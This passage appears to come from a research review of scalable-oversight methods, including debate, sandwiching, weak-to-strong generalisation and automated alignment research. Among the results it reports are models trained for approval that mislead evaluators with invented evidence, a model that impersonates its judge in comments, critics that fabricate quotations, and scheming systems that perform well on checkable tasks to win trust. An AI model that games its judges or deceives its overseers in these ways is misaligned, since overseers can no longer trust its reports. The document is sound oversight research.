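Their data allow another consistency check, because if two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 checked 3,779 pairs of surviving answers and found contradictions in 160 (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from leading models. The researchers take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest. Their wrong answers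 would then agree, and critics drawn from those models would miss the errors.

If a better model appears later, researchers can use it to try to refute the same answers and then recalculate the ranking. This does not help someone who has already relied on an answer that the new model refutes.

The method also needs errors that a critic can point to. These are common in mathematics and programming, where one counterexample refutes a general claim and one failed test shows that a program is faulty. Marro and colleagues say that some other kinds of claim lack such errors, including subjective evaluations and claims that something exists when no example is given. For example, a critic can refute the claim that no trial of a drug has found a certain side effect by producing one trial that did, but to refute the claim that some unnamed trial found it, the critic would have to check every trial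 of the drug.

Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, and they say it is an open question whether it would work for policy analysis or ethics. An overall assessment of a body of evidence is probably among the hardest cases. A review can reach the wrong conclusion by giving slightly too much weight to one study and slightly too little to several others, even if every sentence in it is defensible. A critic who disagrees with the conclusion may then have no single faulty step to show the adjudicator.

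## Experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system

A critic may find a real fault in an AI system's answer and still fail to convince a judge who knows much less about the subject. Researchers can measure how often judges reach the truth in such disputes by posing questions and hiding the known answers from the judge. If a procedure usually leads judges to the right answer, developers have some reason to use it when nobody knows the answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work.

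### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers call it sandwiching because the AI system's ability falls between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the outcome. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Samuel Bowman and others, 2022) describes an early test. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test with stories too long to finish in the time allowed. They scored higher than both the model alone and unaided people.

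In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU results, which had looked like successful supervision. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The researchers reanalysed the conversations and found that participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered wrongly (5.6). This evidence is only suggestive, because participants may have talked for longer about harder questions.

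Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. A model answers 70% of each group correctly. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, they score 82 together, well above either alone. But the person has not caught any of the model's 18 mistakes on those 60 questions. On a test of only questions the person cannot answer, the pair would do no better than the model.

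Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 106 participants. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check the answer. Participants got 73% right with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They would have got 75% right by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

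Participants' own research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Several said they took an answer to be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but people would have even more reason to defer to a more accurate one.

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more structured procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, which would give the system with the right answer an advantage.

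Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with questions about science and technology. One question concerns American policy in the 1970s. Statement A is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. Statement B is that it paid for research into such flights but lost interest after concluding that they were not viable. A is correct. The debate works as follows:

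1. The judge chooses a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign A to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and B to another.
3. Both copies write an opening argument of up to 100 words without seeing the other's. The debater for A points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators had prohibited civil supersonic flights over the country. The debater for B argues that nobody can ban something that does not yet work.
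4. The debaters read each other's arguments and write two more rounds.
5. The judge reads the whole debate, chooses again and gives a new confidence.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In this experiment, the researchers had the consultant argue for the correct statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If the two kinds of session are equally common, a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right only half the time.

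That makes assigned consultancy easy to beat. In ordinary use, a system argues for whichever answer it has reached, which researchers call open consultancy. If the system is right 90% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer is also right 90% of the time. A debate that left judges 80% accurate would then beat assigned consultancy easily and still be worse than accepting the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

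Two sets of experiments on debate from 2024 had different results. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and others) used QuALITY and showed the story to the debaters but not to the judge. Debate helped both human and model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and others) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

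Debaters have an unusual advantage when the text is hidden from the judge, because they can win by quoting a sentence that the judge understands at once. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the improvement in the QuALITY experiments therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate an argument.

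### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues recruited human judges online who lacked expertise in the subjects, and hid no text from them. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

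Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people. Sixteen switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than among people who read a debate, whose confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The significant result compares people's answers before and after a debate, not debate with consultancy. The debate group also began with an unusually low score of 41.3%, which would have been expected to rise even if everyone had guessed at random the second time. With 92 people, the 95% interval around the group's final score of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the consultancy group's final score. The numbers of people who switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong are therefore better evidence for debate than the final accuracy is.

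Combining several people's answers produced higher scores. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, which was also a significant increase. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% just before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

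Results for model judges varied widely:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debaters could offer them little new information. Gemma, a small model, often abandoned correct answers, and its final accuracy was about what guessing would achieve.

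The researchers also told the judge models to start from a particular belief, which was false in half of the cases, so that the judges would have more to learn. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%), but not that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because a model told to hold a false belief may not respond to arguments as a mistaken person would.

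GPT-5.2 answered 85% of these questions correctly without any debate, so someone who only wanted the answers would do much better to ask it than to read a debate and decide. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether people can resist a capable system arguing for something false. On that test, two opposing debaters look safer than a single consultant, though many readers still chose the wrong statement.

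### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used a form of debate in which no model has to defend an assigned answer. One model proposes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of the same model acts as a critic, deciding whether it agrees and explaining why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see each problem in full.

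The researchers calculated an F1 score separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" and averaged the two, to avoid rewarding judges that accept everything. F1 is high only if the judge gives a verdict to most of the solutions that deserve it and to few others. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of 0.41.

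| Debating model | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | under 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | under 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.93 |

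In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic in these pairings was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was on its own. In the other two, the critic was only about as good at this as the judge, so it could add little. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone was not enough for debate to help.

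The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. When the researchers reviewed the judges' reasoning behind correct verdicts, they found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the other models had written.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the explanation fits several of the other results. A debater with access to a hidden story has information that no judge has. Claude Opus 4.5 probably has much more information about supersonic flight than most people, but not much more than GPT-5.2. The gap was wider for Gemma than for GPT-5.2, but Gemma may have been unable to check the arguments.

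In the successful pairings, further rounds of argument made almost no difference, and the judge's final accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer might therefore have done nearly as well by using the critic's verdict directly. To know in advance that the critic is better than the judge, the developer would have to test both on problems with known answers. When nobody has such answers, the developer has to assume that the critic's advantage on easier problems carries over.

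### Success as the gap in ability grows

If each new system is further ahead of its supervisors, a supervision procedure that works today may stop working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this might happen by having language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's supervision. The games were debate; Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them; a contest to hide and detect malicious code; and a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape from a company.

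The researchers gave each model separate ratings for its skill as supervisor and as opponent, using the Elo scale from chess. A supervisor with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A supervisor has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In the code contest, extra ability helped the side hiding malicious code more than the side looking for it.

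A developer could also cross a large gap in ability in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that supervisors have a 400-point advantage in the game over equally able opponents, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Supervising a system 400 points more able in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall chance falls to 52%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

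Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision would succeed when the supervised system was 400 points stronger in general ability than its supervisor. The rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code contest and 9.4% for the escape game, and they were lower for even stronger systems.

Debate's figure is less impressive than the comparison suggests, because a judge choosing at random between two answers would be right in half of all single debates. The main questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions, so more capable judges may have done better partly because they already knew more of the answers. The models in the study are also old now, so the percentages are more useful as an illustration of how success might decline than as forecasts for current systems.

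### Training on a judge's approval

In the experiments so far, the judges' verdicts did not change the systems they judged. Developers also use such verdicts in training, which makes a system more likely to produce whatever its judges approve. If judges approve some wrong answers, training can make those answers more common or more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer QuALITY questions and write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. People then evaluated the models' work on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who evaluated programs had ten.

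| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of these cases. On QuALITY, when the signal came from judgements of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

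After training, an evaluator's approval was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right. If a system is right half the time and evaluators approve 80% of its right answers, the rise in their approval of wrong answers from 41% to 65% lowers the share of approved answers that are right from about 66% to about 55%.

These models were far less capable than current ones, and more time would probably have helped the evaluators. In the programming task, the training signal only imitated human checking. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The size of the effect could be very different in other settings.

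Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem with more recent models and an AI judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, which improved at first and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

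They then added a critic by training the same model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to its peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap left without it.

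The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers to compare against could not see accuracy begin to fall and would not know when to stop training.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every dispute, until the researchers limited their length. Instructions to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the critic gained reward only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply helped with this weaker judge but not with the ordinary one.

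Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic's exploitation of the judge grew worse. Debate can therefore slow the decline in a judge's reliability, but developers still need to test the judge against known answers as training proceeds.

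### Artificial and real gaps in knowledge

Experimenters can create a gap in knowledge between the judge and the system by hiding a document from the judge, or by using a non-expert or a smaller model as the judge. Each of these gaps only partly resembles the one between human experts and a system that surpasses them.

Hiding a document from the judge is probably the least realistic way to make the judge weaker than the system, since a judge who received the document could catch up in a few minutes. Asking non-experts to judge questions about surgery or law is more realistic, because they lack background knowledge that no single quotation can supply. But experts have already worked out the answers to these questions, and often how to explain them, while there may not yet be a simple explanation for a discovery that experts themselves do not understand.

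Smaller models are convenient judges, and a developer might in practice use an older model to supervise a newer one. But Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, so people supervising a much more capable system may fail in different ways. Two systems with similar training may also share a false belief, and a critic that is free to agree will not challenge it.

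Assigned debates avoid that problem only because the experimenters know the answer. In the question about supersonic flights, they made sure that one of the two statements was true and that somebody defended it. On an open question, both candidate answers may be wrong, and a judge who chooses the better-argued one will still be mistaken. Sandwiching also depends on experts who can score the result. Once a system surpasses those experts, researchers can still compare a weak judge with a stronger one, but they cannot tell whether the stronger judge is right.

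Some claims can be checked in ways that work however capable the system is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker is free at the assigned time. If at least 10% of the requirements are violated, the chance that 29 independent random checks all pass is less than 5%, however persuasively the system argues. If only one requirement in 200 is violated, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding it, so the organiser would do better to check them all.

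Zhang and colleagues prove that such guarantees can hold even when people sometimes make mistakes in the checks. But somebody must first establish how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly. For the schedule, the likelihood that a check exposes a false claim can be worked out from the schedule's structure. For an overall safety assessment of an AI agent, nobody knows what share of the possible questions would reveal a wrong conclusion, or whether a non-expert would recognise an answer that did.

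## Whether reliability on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

When nobody can grade a system's answers to the hardest questions in a field, developers can still grade its answers to easier ones and see how its accuracy changes as the questions get harder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which concerns research on making AI systems do what people intend. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well on level 2, which is harder than anything it was trained on, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

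### What the ladder argument assumes

The inference resembles climbing a ladder, and it needs at least four assumptions:

1. The answers that testers treat as correct on level 2 really are correct.
2. The step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2 in whatever makes the system go wrong.
3. The system has learned to give correct answers, and not something else that earns the same marks on levels 1 and 2.
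4. The system does not behave differently when it recognises a question that people can grade.

The third assumption can fail without lowering the test score. Suppose the graders judge 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly on level 2 but only 60% on level 3. A system that has learned to give the answers the graders accept scores 100% on level 2. A system that is always right scores 99%, because the graders mark it wrong whenever they are mistaken. The first system therefore scores slightly higher on the test, even though it will be right only 60% of the time on level 3.

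Carlsmith warns that the argument does not work for a scheming system, which pursues a hidden objective. Such a system could answer well on level 2 so that people trust it on level 3.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) compared such tests to wind tunnels, where engineers try out aircraft parts before anyone flies with them. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. For each of 69 pairs of instruction types, they trained a model on one type and tested it on the other. Six of the pairs went from easy instructions to hard ones.

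At first the results looked very good. After training only on Python programming, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would give 50%. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones, though the paper is inconsistent about whether 75% is the model's accuracy or a percentage of the accuracy it could reach if trained on the hard puzzles.

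The researchers then designed pairs of responses to find out what the model had learned. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Across all the tests, its choices matched the correct answers 66% of the time, but they matched a much cruder rule 70% of the time, which was to pick whichever response the original model, before this training, gave a higher probability as text. On most questions people can check, the better response is also the more probable one, so a test on harder questions of the same sort would not have revealed the difference.

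Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the most difficult pairs into a benchmark and tried seven training methods on it. The best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of them. Accuracy on familiar kinds of question was also a poor guide to which method would do better on new kinds. A standard method called LoRA reached 94% accuracy when the training and test questions were of the same kind, while a method called Mass Mean Shift reached 86%. On new kinds of question, LoRA gained 4 points over the crude rule and Mass Mean Shift gained 12, where a gain of 48 would match training directly on the new kind.

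These models are now very old. The researchers found that larger models transferred better between ordinary kinds of question, but on average they did no better than smaller ones in the tests designed to reveal whether a model had learned the wrong lesson.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later divided difficulty more finely in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took six sets of test questions and estimated how hard each question was from the past answers of more than 4,000 language models. They sorted each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters.

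Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to those a model had learned from, and helped less as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a general exam, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on other easy ones, but its results quickly worsened in the harder half. With large gaps, some models did worse than before training. The same happened when models trained on hard questions were tested on easier ones, so success on the hardest questions does not guarantee success on easy ones.

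Kordi and colleagues also compared their measure of difficulty for models with human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In most cases the two were only weakly correlated. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. This is a problem for the ladder argument because people choose the levels, and an increase in difficulty that looks small to them could be large for the system.

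There are reasons to be cautious about the poor transfer. Some of the groups were very small, with only 117 questions in each for the science exam ARC, and a model may learn little from so few. The researchers trained models to reproduce answers, whereas developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it finds itself. Earlier studies had also reached conflicting results. In one from 2024, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues think such studies were too optimistic because they compared only two or three broad levels of difficulty, which can overlap.

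Newer models may also transfer better. *VisGym* (2026) describes training two vision-language models on easy versions of seven tasks, such as small mazes, and testing them on harder versions. Qwen3-VL generalised better than the older Qwen2.5-VL after identical training. That is encouraging, but it also means a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

In reinforcement learning, a training reward that quickly reaches its maximum may warn developers that a model is not generalising. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models with very few examples, with partly wrong rewards, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of correct answers. In models that generalised, the training reward and the results on other questions rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly reached its maximum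 had mostly memorised rather than generalised. A small Llama model that failed under all three conditions succeeded when the researchers first trained it on worked examples of reasoning and on more text from the subject.

A developer can track the training reward without knowing the answers to the questions that matter, so a reward that levels off early would be a useful reason for doubt. A reward that keeps rising for a long time is weaker evidence that the answers are reliable, because the researchers could confirm the link between a long rise and better answers only on questions they could grade.

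### Learning from a weaker teacher

Other experiments make the teacher worse instead of making the questions harder. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. Like the non-experts in sandwiching, the weak model stands in for future human supervisors. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

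PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

A student can outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If a teacher misjudges 40% of reports at random, the student has no pattern of mistakes to copy and may learn the rule behind the correct verdicts. If the teacher instead accepts every long report, the student can learn to do the same. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that in earlier work students often surpassed their teachers but did not reach the ceiling, partly because they learned some of the teacher's errors. The paper proposes using the teacher's internal activity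 to predict which of its answers are right, then training the student mainly on those. Its title describes the result as "near-lossless", but somebody still needs to show that these predictions remain accurate on questions without known answers.

The strong model may also owe much of its success to what it already knew. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically and assumes that the strong model has learned about the task before the weak teacher is involved, so the teacher only has to draw that knowledge out. That assumption is plausible for a language model that has read many human answers to similar questions. Clymer and colleagues point out that models could do well on all the tasks in their study by imitating human judgement, so methods that work on those tasks may fail on questions that are beyond people, where there are no human answers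 to imitate.

The highest score reported in 2026 came from automated research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people at the AI company spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The student model had about 4 billion parameters and its teacher half a billion. AI agents then worked for a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

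The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had a server that scored their attempts. Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers, so this search would have been impossible on a question that people cannot grade. Agents that try many ideas against one test are also likely to find some that work only on that test. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production".

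A student with a high PGR can also make many mistakes. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time. PGR is also unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher is at 78% and the ceiling is still 80%, a student at 79.5% has a PGR of 0.75, but on a test of 1,000 questions chance alone could easily move the student's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

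### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers could rely on this kind of transfer for an overall safety assessment of a new AI agent. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming to sabotage it, but worry that the research could still contain serious mistakes that nobody notices.

One reason is that review changes which mistakes remain. Suppose a batch of AI-written research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26, of which 18 are subtle. If the developer then trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts, and this removes all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, the reviewers will find only two errors in the next batch. That looks like a huge improvement, but they still miss 18 subtle errors.

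Human researchers also write for reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI systems because training optimises their work much more strongly for approval. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Reviewers will have less time for each paper if AI systems write many more of them. Some correct solutions may also depend on arguments that no person can follow.

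The paper gives an argument and examples but does not measure how often such errors survive. In the earlier experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained for human approval. This supports the paper's reasoning about training, though the evaluators had little time.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system that assesses safety has to be right the first time, because developers might discover that its assessment was too optimistic only after they had released a dangerous agent.

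Bowkis and colleagues describe the transfer problem in terms of a true task and a training proxy. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task developers can grade. Good performance on the proxy may carry over to the true task, but if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, a system that predicts their results perfectly may have learned little about honesty.

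The developers could test the transfer by grading the system's work on the true task, but they used a proxy because they could not do that reliably. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the transfer or a better way of grading the true task, perhaps debate or another method of scalable oversight. With such a grading method, they could in principle train on the true task directly, though using the proxy might still take fewer resources.

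AI systems have improved a great deal at writing, which, like safety assessment, lacks clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues do not count this as evidence that reliability on checkable tasks carries over to safety assessments. People can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

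Suppose the developers initially think there is a 10% chance that the agent is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of giving a reassuring result if the agent is honest and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If all ten papers are reassuring and they are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, and the chance falls to about 0.01%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, each paper has an 80% chance of being reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. After the ten papers, the chance of scheming is then about 2.2%, roughly 200 times higher than if the theory were certain to be right. Further papers that use the same theory would barely change this figure, because they would probably be reassuring even if the theory were wrong. One paper that tested the theory itself would help more than ten more that assumed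 it.

This is the same problem as correlated errors between AI judges, but harder to measure, because researchers may not know which assumptions the papers share. Copies of one AI system may also have produced the papers, and reviewers with the same blind spots may have approved them. Asking the system to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then depend on its judgement about which papers matter.

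Mapping the shared assumptions would reduce the risk. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineering, where safety analysts already draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest testing whether AI agents can forecast sets of related events, which would show whether the agents account for such dependence on tasks that can be scored.

### Substitutes with known answers

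Researchers cannot grade the true task, so Bowkis and colleagues propose studying two kinds of substitute. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist cannot, as in sandwiching experiments. Researchers could train a system using only the non-specialists' feedback, then have specialists count the remaining errors.

The other substitute is finished research that came out after the system's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could train copies of a system on different proxies and see which copy reaches the conclusions that later work supported. Using older models would give them more finished research to test on. They could also give an agent the notes, code and early drafts from a completed project and ask it to continue from there.

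These experiments would test the step that the ladder argument usually has to assume, from feedback people can give to answers they could not have graded at the time. They could also show that a proxy is bad before anyone relied on it. However, finished research consists of questions that people managed to settle, and a proxy that works on those may still fail on questions that people have no method to settle. For example, later experiments may confirm how a model behaves on a test, but not whether a much more capable agent would behave the same way after release.

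### Empirical and conceptual research

How much this matters depends partly on how much of the work can be tested. Carlsmith divides research into three types. In the first, success means improving a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret experiments and choose new ones, but they can test ideas against data or check them mathematically. The third is conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future. Researchers can't use either kind of check there, so they can only think about whether an argument is right.

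He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. AI systems could then run many experiments on how models generalise and how to supervise them, and the results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with the conceptual part. He also points out that the first automated researchers would only need to match the best human experts, so their work should be easier to judge than that of a system far beyond human ability.

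Bowkis and colleagues would probably place the boundary elsewhere, because they argue that even work that looks easy to check includes many judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Each choice may seem minor, but together they affect whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The two sides disagree more about how much conceptual work is hidden in empirical work than about whether conceptual work is hard to evaluate.

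Carlsmith's other reason for hope is that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. He gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because an ordinary person could hardly have invented it. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. A convincing research paper is better evidence if people have good reason to think the system that wrote it was trying to get the answer right. Tests of generalisation and tools for examining a model's internal workings can supply some of that reason.

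### Testing a way of reasoning

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would make it reasonable to leave most decisions about AI risk to AI systems. One common objection is that human experts on AI safety disagree so much that sound judgement in the field must be very hard. Greenblatt replies that if people did the work instead, they would have "the exact same issues". The disagreement is therefore a reason for caution about AI safety work in general, but not a reason to prefer human researchers.

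The reply covers expert disagreement but not the claim by Bowkis and colleagues that AI systems' errors would be harder for reviewers to notice than human errors. If that claim is right, research done by AI systems could be less reliable than research done by humans, even on equally difficult questions.

Greenblatt also thinks researchers can test AI systems in a way that they cannot test human experts. They can give a system a particular way of weighing evidence, restrict what it knows and see how well it does in many settings where they know the answer. A human expert has usually made few recorded predictions and cannot forget how events turned out. If one way of reasoning did best in economics, biology and military history, that would be some reason to use it for questions about AI. Greenblatt acknowledges that it may be hard to find settings similar enough to the questions that matter.

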